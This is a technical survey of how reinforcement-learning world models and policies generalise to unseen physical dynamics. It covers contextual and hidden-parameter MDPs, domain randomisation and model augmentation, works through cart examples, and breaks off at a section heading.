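# Generalisation to unseen dynamics in reinforcement learning: learned world models, policies and context encoding

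## World models, policies and environments whose dynamics vary

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It usually learns under one fixed set of physical rules and often fails when the rules change, for example when a robot has a heavier load, a slipperier floor or a weaker motor than it practised with. Generalisation to unseen dynamics is the ability to cope with such changes. The problem affects two learned components, the world model, which predicts what an action will do, and the policy, which chooses the action. Much of the research tries to make one world model or one policy work under many sets of rules by giving it a description of the current rules.

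### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At each time step the environment has a state s, a full description of its configuration, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s', and the agent receives a reward r, a number that scores the step. The transition function p(s' | s, a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state. In the standard formulation, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states, actions, rewards, transition function and distribution of starting states then make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

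A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. For tasks without a fixed end, researchers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, to keep the sum finite.

Often the agent receives only an observation o of the state. A single camera image, for example, shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. The process is then a partially observable MDP, and a sensible policy uses the whole history of observations and actions, for instance through a recurrent network. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy with memory can adapt to its environment during an episode without changing its weights. Most methods for unseen dynamics depend on this kind of adaptation.

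### Two uses of a world model

A world model is a learned approximation of the transition function. Some predict the next state, and others predict the next image. The visual world model in *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has an encoder that turns an image into a vector z and a predictor F that estimates the next vector from z and the action a, ẑ' = F(z, a). Training compares each estimate with the encoding of the actual next image.

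The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use a world model's predictions to choose actions, searching at decision time and training a policy beforehand. Many authors search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), and *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procedure. The planner draws candidate action sequences from a probability distribution. It runs each sequence through the world model, feeding every predicted state back in as the next input, and scores the result with a reward function that Lee and colleagues assume is known. It then moves the distribution towards the best-scoring sequences and draws again. After a few rounds the agent executes one action, observes what happened and plans again. Yan and colleagues plan in much the same way, but score the sequences by predicted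 distance to a goal image.

The alternative is to train the policy in imagination, on trajectories that the world model generates. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme and builds on the Dreamer family of agents. A critic network estimates the future reward from each imagined state, and an actor network, the policy, is updated to favour actions that lead to higher estimates. From time to time, the agent collects new data in the real environment, which improve the world model and then the policy.

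When the dynamics vary, it matters whether an agent plans with its world model or acts with a policy trained in imagination. A planner uses the world model at every step, so a better prediction changes its behaviour immediately. A policy trained in imagination finishes learning before it reaches the test environment, and has trained only on dynamics that the world model could generate. For the policy to act differently on ice and on gravel, it needs information about the surface, as the world model does.

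### Families of environments

An ordinary MDP has a single transition function. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the contextual Markov decision process (cMDP) to describe a family of MDPs. A cMDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is a set of contexts, S and A are the shared states and actions, and M maps each context c to an MDP with its own transition function, rewards and starting states. If only the dynamics differ, the transition functions can be written as one function with the context as an extra argument, p(s' | s, a, c). The context might be a mass, a coefficient of friction or the strength of gravity, and it stays the same throughout an episode.

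One could instead include the context in the state and keep a single large MDP. Hallak and colleagues advised against this because no transition leads from one context to another, so the large MDP splits into unconnected parts and loses generalising power. Kirk and colleagues do include the context in the state, but require it to stay fixed within an episode. The two definitions cover the same problems, but the later one makes it obvious that a cMDP with an unobserved context is a partially observable problem.

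Whether the agent observes the context is a separate choice. Hallak and colleagues used the example of a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, and concentrated on contexts that the site has to infer from visitors' behaviour. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, instead assumed that the learner sees the context before each episode, as a doctor has a patient's baseline measurements before treatment.

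Neither of these papers assumes a probability distribution over contexts. Modi and colleagues even let an adversary choose the sequence. The split between training and test contexts that now defines the problem belongs to the work on generalisation. Lee and colleagues drew training environments from one distribution and test environments from another, and Röder and colleagues write the two as p_train(c) and p_eval(c). The learner gathers experience with c drawn from p_train(c). It should then find a policy π that maximises

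E over c ~ p_eval(c) of [ expected return of π under p(s' | s, a, c) ]

without any retraining. For a world model taken alone, the corresponding aim is a low prediction error on transitions from contexts drawn from p_eval(c). How hard either task is depends largely on how far the test contexts lie from the training ones.

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) proposed a formalism for the case in which the agent never observes c. Its examples are a bat of unknown length and weight, a cup with an unknown amount of liquid, and an unfamiliar car. In a hidden-parameter MDP, a parameter vector θ is drawn from a prior distribution at the start of each task, the dynamics are T(s' | s, a, θ), and the reward function is the same for every θ. The agent knows when a new task begins but not the new value of θ. This is a special kind of partially observable MDP,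 and it is easier than the general case because the hidden quantity stays constant during a task.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested the idea on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upright. A policy learned for one pair of masses generally does badly with another. Their method learned how the dynamics vary from eight mass settings, then estimated the hidden parameters of each test pendulum while acting on it. It came close to the best achievable performance within 5 episodes, while an agent that started from one model fitted to all the training data took 15. The agents practised on the test pendulum during these episodes and replanned after each one, so the result is evidence of fast adaptation but tells us little about performance on the first attempt.

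### Why similar contexts should behave alike

Nothing in the definition of a cMDP connects one context with another. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, state the consequence flatly: without further structure or prior knowledge, generalising from a few contexts is impossible. The structure that most authors assume is smoothness. In the version of Modi and colleagues there is a distance d between contexts and a constant L such that, for every state and action,

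‖p(· | s, a, c₁) − p(· | s, a, c₂)‖₁ ≤ L · d(c₁, c₂).

The left-hand side is the sum of the differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities. If the contexts are close, so are the probabilities, and data from one context can substitute for data from the other.

Modi and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that covers the space of contexts with small balls and treats all the contexts in a ball as one MDP. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover a space of n parameters grows like (1/r)^n, and so does their bound on the number of episodes in which the learner performs poorly. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth by assuming only smoothness. Learning is therefore far harder when mass, friction, gravity and motor strength vary together than when only one of them varies. The inequality also becomes weaker as d grows. Its left-hand side can never exceed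 2, so once L · d reaches 2 it holds for any dynamics and can't justify predictions far outside the training range.

This version is too strict for deterministic physics, because it assigns the maximum distance of 2 even to two next states that are a millimetre apart. Chapman and colleagues therefore assume that the next state itself changes smoothly with the context. They prove that, under this assumption, linear extrapolation from a single training context gives estimates of long-run reward whose error grows with the square of the distance from that context. Röder and colleagues make a similar smoothness assumption in their theory, and Lee and colleagues expect success on "nearby" unseen dynamics because they assume that similar contexts behave similarly.

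Rules without a numerical value fit this scheme badly. In one of Lee and colleagues' environments, a simulated running robot has one randomly chosen actuator disabled, and there is no obvious distance between a disabled front knee and a disabled rear ankle. Setting the distance between any two such contexts to 1 leaves the assumption with no content, because L = 2 then satisfies the inequality for every family of dynamics. Sometimes a better description supplies a distance. A disabled motor, for example, can be treated as a motor of strength zero, on a scale that also contains weak motors, but a new kind of collision has no such scale. For this reason Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, kept to continuous parameters and called generalisation to unseen discrete values "not well-defined".

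Yan and colleagues tested rules of this sort in a grid world with hidden laws of movement. When they withheld a rule under which a gate blocks horizontal movement, recorded transitions from the test environment raised the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy fell on the moves that the gate should have blocked, because the model often predicted motion through it. Generalisation was better for new combinations of familiar rules. A model trained on single rules predicted the outcome for unseen pairs correctly 31.6% of the time without such transitions and 69.3% of the time with 256 of them. New combinations of familiar rules are thus a middle case, in which some generalisation occurs but smoothness in a number does not explain it.

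### Changes that are not changes of dynamics

Kirk and colleagues distinguish four things that can vary between environments: the starting states, the dynamics, the way states give rise to observations, and the reward. For a driverless car, a new city changes the starting states, a wet road changes the dynamics, dusk changes the camera image, and a new destination changes the reward. The agent should ignore a change of lighting as far as it can, but it has to detect a change of grip and drive differently. It usually has to be told about a new goal, because it cannot infer where the passenger wants to go from how the car responds to the brakes.

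Benchmarks tend to mix changes in dynamics with other changes. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 19 vary the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. A rise in prediction error in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that the model has trouble with new dynamics. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room world and tested them in the others. When the input was the agent's position and direction, prediction error rose in the unseen rooms, most where the positions were furthest outside the training range. The results were different with another representation of the same rooms.

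Environments can also look the same but have different dynamics. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opaque bottle, which looks the same full or empty but moves differently when pushed. In other tasks the image shows the context, such as the length of a pole that the agent must balance.

### What the agent experiences before the test

If the context is hidden and cannot be inferred from the image, an agent can identify it only by interacting with the environment. Methods differ in how much interaction with the test environment they allow, but the label "zero-shot" does not distinguish between them.

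Some models receive no data from the new environment before they have to predict. The agents of *Before We Adapt* entered the unseen rooms with fixed parameters and had to predict at once. Others use the history of the current episode. The network of Röder and colleagues infers the context from a short window of the most recent observations and actions, so it has little evidence in the first steps and more later. A third group collects an exploratory clip first. In PhysiCalWorld, the method of Luo and colleagues, the agent performs random or scripted actions in the test scene, and a network condenses the recording into a single vector that informs all later predictions in that scene. The clip has to include contact or motion, since a recording in which nothing moves holds no evidence about mass or friction.

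Papers on all three kinds of method use the term "zero-shot", but the methods have in common only that no weights change at test time. Kirk and colleagues define the term more narrowly. They rule out data collected from the test environment beforehand but let the policy adapt within the single episode on which it is judged, so using the episode's own history would qualify and using the exploratory clip would not. In Prasanna and colleagues' version, the agent has no prior experience of the test environment but receives the true value of the context, such as the strength of gravity. Success there shows that the agent can use this information, but not whether it could have inferred it.

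### Accurate prediction and high return

Generalisation can mean that a world model predicts well under new dynamics or that an agent earns a high return under them, and either can occur without the other. In the simplest test of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, a cart must balance poles of different masses and lengths. With 50 transitions from a new pole, their method predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity with a mean squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, against 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a single model fitted to all the training data. However, the best policy for every pole is to push left when it falls to the left, so knowing the context could not have improved the optimal behaviour.

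Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A world model is trained to maximise the likelihood of its next-step predictions, but the agent needs good decisions, and in their experiments higher likelihood did not always go with better decisions. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few states that matter most for the task, or inaccurate on average but good enough in those states. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how this can happen with images. A network of limited capacity may use it to model the background, which fills most of the pixels, and neglect the small moving object that matters for control. By 2023 there were enough remedies for Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) to survey them in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

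The mismatch between prediction accuracy and control performance persists when the model is given evidence about the dynamics. Yan and colleagues trained world models for their grid world with increasing amounts of computation and measured how much 256 transitions from the test environment helped each one. At the largest budget, these transitions raised prediction accuracy by 34.5 percentage points, close to the peak gain of 34.9. They raised navigation success by 26.6 points, down from a peak gain of 45.9 at a smaller budget. Many studies report only prediction or only control. For example, *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a hidden wind or force matters to next-step prediction, but does not train policies or compare returns.

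## What goes wrong without context, and how far varied training helps

A world model that receives only a state and an action has to give the same prediction in every environment where they occur. If the environments differ in their dynamics, no single prediction can be right in all of them. Training therefore produces a compromise, which under the most common loss is an average of the outcomes.

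### One prediction for two carts

Let y be the quantity that the model has to predict, such as the change in a cart's speed, and let f(s, a) be the prediction. If training minimises the squared error, the expected error for a given state and action has two parts:

E[(y − f(s, a))² | s, a] = Var(y | s, a) + (E[y | s, a] − f(s, a))².

The model cannot affect the first part, the variance of y. It can bring the second part to zero by predicting the mean of y. When each context c has its own deterministic rule f_c, that mean is

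f*(s, a) = Σ_c p(c | s, a) f_c(s, a).

The best prediction is an average over the contexts that fit the input. Each context c is weighted by p(c | s, a), its share of the training examples with that state and action.

A cart on a level, frictionless track weighs 1 kg or 4 kg with equal probability, and the training data contain both masses equally often at every speed. A push of 10 N for 0.1 s adds 1.0 m/s to the light cart and 0.25 m/s to the heavy one. The best single prediction is 0.625 m/s, which is wrong by 0.375 m/s for both. More data or a larger network would not help, because the remaining error is the variance term. The prediction is also wrong for a cart of the average mass, 2.5 kg, which would gain 0.4 m/s. A gain of 0.625 m/s corresponds to a 1.6 kg cart.

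The error grows when the model predicts further ahead. After 2 s of pushing, the light cart has covered 20 m and is moving at 20 m/s, while the heavy one has covered 5 m and is moving at 5 m/s. The model predicts 12.5 m and 12.5 m/s, so it is wrong by 7.5 m and 7.5 m/s for either cart.

A model that predicts a probability distribution does little better. Trained on these carts, a model with a Gaussian output would learn a mean of 0.625 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.375 m/s, which is a fair description of one push. To predict 20 pushes, it draws a new random value at each step, so the deviations partly cancel. The predicted final speeds have a standard deviation of 0.375 × √20, or about 1.7 m/s, although the real carts finish 7.5 m/s above and below the mean. Even if the model predicted exactly two equally likely outcomes, 1.0 and 0.25 m/s, only about one simulated run in 524,000 would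 use the same mass for all 20 pushes. Such a model treats the mass as changing from push to push, whereas a real cart keeps one mass for the whole episode.

The weights in the average can also hide the problem, so that a model without context looks accurate on data from familiar behaviour but fails once the behaviour changes. If every training episode starts from rest and lasts 2 s, only the light cart ever goes faster than 5 m/s. At 12 m/s the best prediction is then exactly 1.0 m/s, the light cart's change in velocity. The training error falls, but the prediction is four times too large for a heavy cart that starts a test at 12 m/s.

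### What a few transitions reveal

The cart's own response to a push contains the missing information. Write θ for 1/m, and suppose that transition i gives a noisy measurement of the change in speed, Δv_i = θ F_i Δt + ε_i, where the noise ε_i has standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate of θ is

θ̂ = Σ F_i Δt Δv_i / Σ (F_i Δt)²,

and its standard deviation is σ / √(Σ (F_i Δt)²). For n pushes of 10 N lasting 0.1 s each, F Δt is 1 N·s, and the standard deviation is simply σ/√n.

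Suppose the speed sensor is noisy, with σ = 0.5 m/s. An agent that decides between the two carts by checking whether θ̂ is above or below 0.625, the midpoint of 1 and 0.25, would choose wrongly 23% of the time after one transition, 7% after four and 0.1% after sixteen. Once it has the right mass, it predicts the next 2 s exactly. Sixteen transitions take 1.6 s, so that much experience almost always removes an error that no amount of training without context could remove.

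A transition helps identify the mass only if a force is applied. If the force is zero, the speed stays the same whatever the mass, and the denominator of the estimate is zero, so even a thousand such transitions give no information about the mass. The information grows with the square of the force, so a 1 N push gives a hundredth as much as a 10 N push. The length of a history is therefore a poor measure of how much it reveals about the dynamics.

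An 8 kg cart has θ = 0.125, which is below the training range of 0.25 to 1. The formula still estimates θ correctly because it does not depend on the training range, but the network that uses the estimate may fail. The true rule, Δv = θ F Δt, is linear in θ and holds for every cart. The network may not have learned this rule, because the training loss does not constrain its predictions for θ below 0.25. If it treats the 8 kg cart as a 4 kg one, it predicts a Δv of 0.25 m/s instead of 0.125 m/s, and after 2 s it predicts 5 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s.

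How far the cart lies outside the range depends on the choice of parameter. An 8 kg cart is 4 kg beyond a range 3 kg wide, but in terms of θ = 1/m it is only 0.125 beyond a range 0.75 wide. Even an infinitely heavy cart would be only 0.25 beyond it. Light carts have no such limit, because θ grows without bound as the mass approaches zero and is already 2 at 0.5 kg.

### Errors that accumulate, and planners that exploit them

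When a model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, each new error adds to the old ones. Let ε be the largest error in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. After T steps the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With L = 1 the bound is Tε, which gives the error of 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 m/s in the cart's speed. With L = 1.1 it is about 57ε after 20 steps. With L below 1, as in a strongly damped system, it never exceeds ε/(1 − L). A pole balanced on a cart is unstable, so small errors grow quickly. Lee and colleagues report that even a minimal change in the pole's mass makes a standard model's next-step predictions inaccurate and its plans poor. The actual error may also exceed the bound, because a wrong prediction can carry the model into states absent from its training data, where the one-step error may be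 larger than ε.

Replanning at every step limits the damage, since each new plan starts from the observed state, but it can't help when the planner acts too late. Suppose a cart approaches a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes can apply at most 10 N. The light cart needs 5 m to stop and the heavy cart needs 20 m, but the averaging model predicts 8 m. A planner rewarded for arriving quickly will start to brake 8 m from the wall. The heavy cart then hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s, and replanning can't prevent this because the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

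Planning also makes prediction errors worse, because the planner chooses the action sequence with the highest predicted score. That score is the true score plus an error, so the planner tends to pick sequences whose error is positive. If 1,000 candidate sequences are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen sequence's predicted score is on average 3.2 too high, although the errors average zero. A more thorough search finds still larger errors. The same thing happens when a policy trains in imagination. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* that the policy can exploit an inaccurate model and learn behaviour that fails in the real environment.

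Ensembles, a common defence, give little protection against a hidden context. The method is to train several networks and distrust predictions on which they disagree. But networks trained on the same mixture of light and heavy carts all converge on 0.625 m/s, so their predictions agree and are all wrong.

### Why uncertainty calls for memory

An agent trained only with 1 kg and 4 kg carts cannot reliably predict how an 8 kg cart will respond, even if it observes the mass, because many transition functions fit its training data but give different results for the new cart. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) built a general argument on this observation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, claiming that limited training makes a problem partially observable at test time, even when the state contains everything the agent would need.

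The argument starts from a prior distribution P(M) over possible MDPs. The training evidence D turns it into a posterior P(M | D), which gives high probability to the MDPs that fit the evidence. This posterior defines a new problem, the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Each episode begins by drawing one MDP M from the posterior. The agent acts in M until the episode ends and observes the state s but not M, so the full hidden state is the pair (M, s).

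Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP. Known results about POMDPs therefore apply to generalisation. The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about M, and the best policy without memory is generally stochastic.

They illustrate both facts with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category. It loses one point for each wrong guess, and the episode continues with the same picture until it guesses right. The picture determines the answer, so the problem is fully observed. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to name one category for each picture and to repeat it indefinitely when it was wrong. Two variants did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in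 training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order of probability.

Suppose the agent gives three categories probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it always guesses the most probable category, it never succeeds in 40% of cases. If it tries the categories from most to least probable, it makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, its best strategy is to guess at random, with each category's chance proportional to the square root of its probability, which leads to about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

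When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best behaviour can be suboptimal in every one of the possible environments. On the track, a driver who doesn't know the cart's mass does well to tap the brakes while still 25 m from the wall and see how much the cart slows, though a driver who knew the mass would never do this. Training a policy to do as well as possible in each known environment therefore does not reward gathering information. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the policy does not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is.

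They also tested a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy that gives weight to any action at least one of the four favours. They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and matched PPO in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below that of an untrained random policy, and LEEP avoided this decline.

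These results support the claim that uncertainty matters, but the experiment did not test whether memory helps under new dynamics, because Procgen levels differ mainly in layout and appearance and LEEP's theory concerns policies without memory. The theorem also assumes that the prior covers the true environment, and nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic problem. Uncertainty does not always reduce performance, since one policy may be best in every plausible environment, as in the pole-balancing test of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris.

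### Domain randomisation

The oldest remedy in deep reinforcement learning is domain randomisation, which varies the dynamics during training without giving the agent any other help to adapt. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new physical parameters at random, and training maximises the average return over these draws.

What the policy learns from this depends on whether it has memory. In the example of the cart approaching the wall at 10 m/s, a policy that sees only position and speed has to use one braking point for both carts. If crashes are heavily penalised, it learns a robust compromise and brakes 20 m from the wall, which slows the light cart 15 m earlier than necessary. A policy with memory can tap the brakes for 0.1 s, observe whether the speed falls by 1.0 or 0.25 m/s, and choose its braking point accordingly. It trains on the same carts with the same objective,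 yet learns to identify the context without being told what a context is.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of policy on a real robot. They trained the policies entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table with a Fetch robot arm. The simulator varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the damping of each joint (from 0.2 to 20 times), the puck's mass and friction, the delay between actions and the sensor noise. One policy used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. Another saw only the current state, and a third also received the last eight states and actions. During training, a separate network that estimated future reward received the true parameters, but the policies never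 did.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomised training | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 28 |
| Last eight steps as input, randomised training | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 20 |
| Current state only, randomised training | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomisation | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10 |

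Randomisation clearly helped, since the policy trained on one set of parameters never succeeded on the real arm, while a memoryless policy trained on many sets succeeded in two thirds of its trials. The evidence for memory is weaker. The recurrent policy's lead over each of the other two randomised policies is only about one and a half times the uncertainty in the difference, so the real trials suggest an advantage but don't establish one.

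Peng and colleagues tested which variations mattered by retraining the recurrent policy with one of them switched off at a time. Its success rate on the real robot fell from 0.89 to 0.25 without sensor noise, to 0.29 with a fixed delay between actions, to 0.48 with fixed puck friction and to 0.64 with fixed arm masses. Designers have to think of such variations in advance, since randomisation can prepare a policy only for the kinds of change that the simulator includes. The policy trained with all the variations still succeeded in 0.91 of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the underside of the puck, a change that had not been simulated.

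Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) automated the choice of ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained a robot hand to manipulate the cube, while an ordinary solver program worked out which faces to turn. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single simulated environment calibrated against the real hand. It repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others at random and measures how well the policy does. The range expands at that end if average performance exceeds an upper threshold and contracts if it falls below a lower one, so training gets harder only as fast as the policy improves.

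Akkaya and colleagues used a recurrent policy and hypothesised that, as the variety of environments grows, a network of limited size can no longer store a separate solution for each one, so it has to learn a general procedure for adapting during the episode. They called this emergent meta-learning and reported clear signs of it in the trained policy. After training only in simulation, the hand solved the cube in the real world. Training took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, during which the team also improved the simulator and changed the network, so the final success alone can't show how much the variety contributed.

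Both projects needed a simulator with adjustable physics and a great deal of computation. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) warn in *Dynamic Context Scheduling* that training on a very broad distribution of dynamics can make an agent unlearn good behaviour, because different environments may require opposite actions. Memory can resolve this conflict only if the policy uses it to tell the environments apart, which may depend on how many environments it trains on and how long a history it receives. The same question arises for Dreamer agents trained with randomisation, whose world models also have a recurrent state.

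### Varying a model learned from one environment

Domain randomisation is impossible when the only data come from one real machine and no simulator exists. Augmented World Models (Ball et al.) addresses this case by randomising a learned model instead of a simulator. It uses a fixed dataset from a single environment to train a policy meant to work when the mass or damping changes.

The method first trains an ensemble of world models on the dataset. To train the policy, it takes a transition from state s to state s', computes the change δ = s' − s, and replaces the next state with

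s + z ⊙ δ,

where z is a vector of random factors, one for each state variable, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The reward stays as it was. The policy receives z as an extra input, so it can learn a different behaviour for each kind of change. In the cart example this works well for speed. A model learned from the 1 kg cart becomes a model of the 4 kg cart when z = 0.25 multiplies the change in speed.

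The true z is unknown at test time, so the agent estimates it during the episode. It fits a small linear model to the state changes observed so far, divides this model's prediction by the original world model's prediction, and uses the ratio as z at the next step. The linear model usually became accurate within 100 steps, and the method needs no reward signal at test time.

Ball and colleagues compared their method with MOPO, an earlier method that trains a policy inside a learned model and reduces the reward where the model is uncertain. They used four datasets for each of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They tested HalfCheetah on 49 combinations of mass and damping, each from 0.25 to 1.75 times the original value, and Walker2d on 25. Their method had the higher average return in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gains were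 largest on datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, where the average return rose from 1,590 with MOPO to 2,885 for HalfCheetah and from 1,062 to 2,521 for Walker2d. On a medium-quality dataset, HalfCheetah's return barely rose, from 2,954 to 2,967.

Much of the improvement came from the augmentation itself. Estimating z during the episode raised HalfCheetah's return by only about 80 points on average, compared with a policy that always assumed no change. On a four-legged robot with one disabled leg, returns were 1,370 for MOPO, 1,572 with the augmentation alone and 1,680 with the estimate. The estimate lowered returns when HalfCheetah's limbs were resized, from 5,194 to 4,968 for one set of enlarged limbs. The researchers suggest that a linear model may be too simple there, or that multiplying the changes may not reproduce the new dynamics.

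The track example illustrates the second explanation. Because z has a separate factor for each variable, it can halve the change in position and leave the speed alone. A cart moving at 10 m/s then covers 0.5 m in 0.1 s instead of 1 m, which no change of mass could cause, so the policy trains partly on impossible dynamics. The method also cannot produce some changes that do occur. If the track slopes downhill, a coasting cart speeds up, but a model learned on a level track predicts no change in speed, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

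### Extrapolating from a single context

If the equations of motion are known, there is a more principled way to invent nearby environments. Chapman and colleagues, whose theorem on linear extrapolation bounds the resulting error in long-run reward, turned it into a training method called context sample enhancement. The agent collects transitions in one context c₀. For a small change Δc, the method keeps the state and action of each transition and replaces the next state s' with

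s' + (∂s'/∂c) Δc,

where the derivative describes how the next state would shift if the context changed slightly. It corrects the reward in a similar way and gives the agent c₀ + Δc as the context. The policy thus trains on approximate data from contexts that it never visited.

The cart example shows that the approximation is accurate only near the mass where the derivative is taken. At 1 kg, the derivative of the change in speed with respect to mass is −1 m/s per kilogram. For a 1.1 kg cart the method predicts a change in speed of 0.900 m/s, close to the true value of 0.909 m/s. For the 4 kg cart it predicts −2 m/s, which would mean that a forward push sends the cart backwards. The range over which the method is accurate depends on the choice of parameter, even when the choices are physically equivalent. If the context were 1/m instead of m, the rule would be linear and the extrapolation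 exact at any mass.

Chapman and colleagues kept Δc at a distance of 0.1. They compared their method with ordinary training in one context and with local domain randomisation, which collects real transitions from contexts equally close to c₀. Their method usually matched local randomisation without using those transitions. On a pendulum whose gravity and target position varied, both methods did consistently better than ordinary training. In the tests with simulated running robots, the context set the desired speed, direction or destination, so those results concern new goals rather than new dynamics.

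The advantage could disappear far from the training context. Ordinary training did best on the pendulum once its mass exceeded about 1.6 (the training value was 1), and on a cart-pole task when gravity changed. Local randomisation also did worse than ordinary training in both cases, so the linear approximation cannot fully explain the result. Training in a small neighbourhood, even with exact data, does not guarantee good behaviour well outside it.

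The theorem also requires a small discount factor γ when errors can grow from step to step. For example, γ has to be below 0.5 if a step preserves the distance between states and the policy's action changes by one unit for each unit of change in the state. Most of the experiments used 0.99. The method requires deterministic transitions, a context that the agent can see, and the derivatives of the dynamics, so it suits a known simulator with few available settings better than a real robot whose load is unknown.

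### Changing the context during an episode

Mráz and Biedenkapp vary the dynamics within training episodes. Ordinary randomisation keeps a pole's length fixed for a whole episode, but in their method the length may oscillate as a sine wave, drift steadily, follow a random walk or jump to a new value. The tests always use a fixed context. They use the variation only to train a better policy, not to model real changes in pole length.

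Policies were trained with PPO on three tasks: balancing a pole of varying length, walking with a load in varying positions on the body, and driving a car with an off-centre load, using images as input. In each task some policies could see the current context and others could not. The scores below are averages over test contexts inside and outside the training range, taken at the end of training. Each is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the training runs.

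| Training | Pole balancing | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed context, visible | 429.0 | 31.0 | −85.9 |
| Fixed context, hidden | 410.0 | 91.9 | 103.6 |
| Best changing schedule, visible | 468.2 | 151.4 | −35.2 |
| Best changing schedule, hidden | 462.9 | 131.1 | 592.3 |

The best schedule beat the fixed context in every comparison, but Mráz and Biedenkapp tried many schedules and report the one with the highest score, with no such selection for the fixed context. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is, as it does in planning. This could account for part of the 39-point gain in pole balancing, but hardly for the rise from 103.6 to 592.3 in driving. In driving, the policies that saw the context failed under both kinds of training, so giving a policy more information can make learning worse.

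It is unclear why the changing context helps. In pole balancing, the agent visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of all possible state cells under every type of training, and a similar check on the walking task also found no difference, so the benefit probably doesn't come from visiting more varied states. Mráz and Biedenkapp conclude that it comes from the order in which the agent experiences states and contexts. A simpler explanation is that the agent may benefit from seeing more contexts, which their count of states doesn't measure. A pole whose length swings between two values also passes through all the lengths in between, which training with a few fixed lengths leaves out.

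Multi-stage schedules found by automatic search did not consistently beat the best single schedule. The search covered fewer types of schedule and scored each candidate with only three or four training runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether stages help.

Changing the context during training has a further drawback for a policy that infers its context from history. The estimate of the cart's mass improved with more transitions because they all came from the same cart. If the mass changes between transitions, older ones become misleading, and training would favour a recurrent policy that relies on the most recent ones. The policy would then learn to discard older transitions, even though they are still valid evidence at test time, when the mass stays fixed.

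## How generalisation to new dynamics is measured

Every result on unseen dynamics depends on which physical parameters researchers vary and over what ranges, what the agent observes, and how they condense thousands of test episodes into one number. Mráz and Biedenkapp, for example, tested their policies on poles shorter and longer than any in training, and had to choose how much shorter and longer. Changing any of these choices can change which of two methods looks better.

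### The first common test suites

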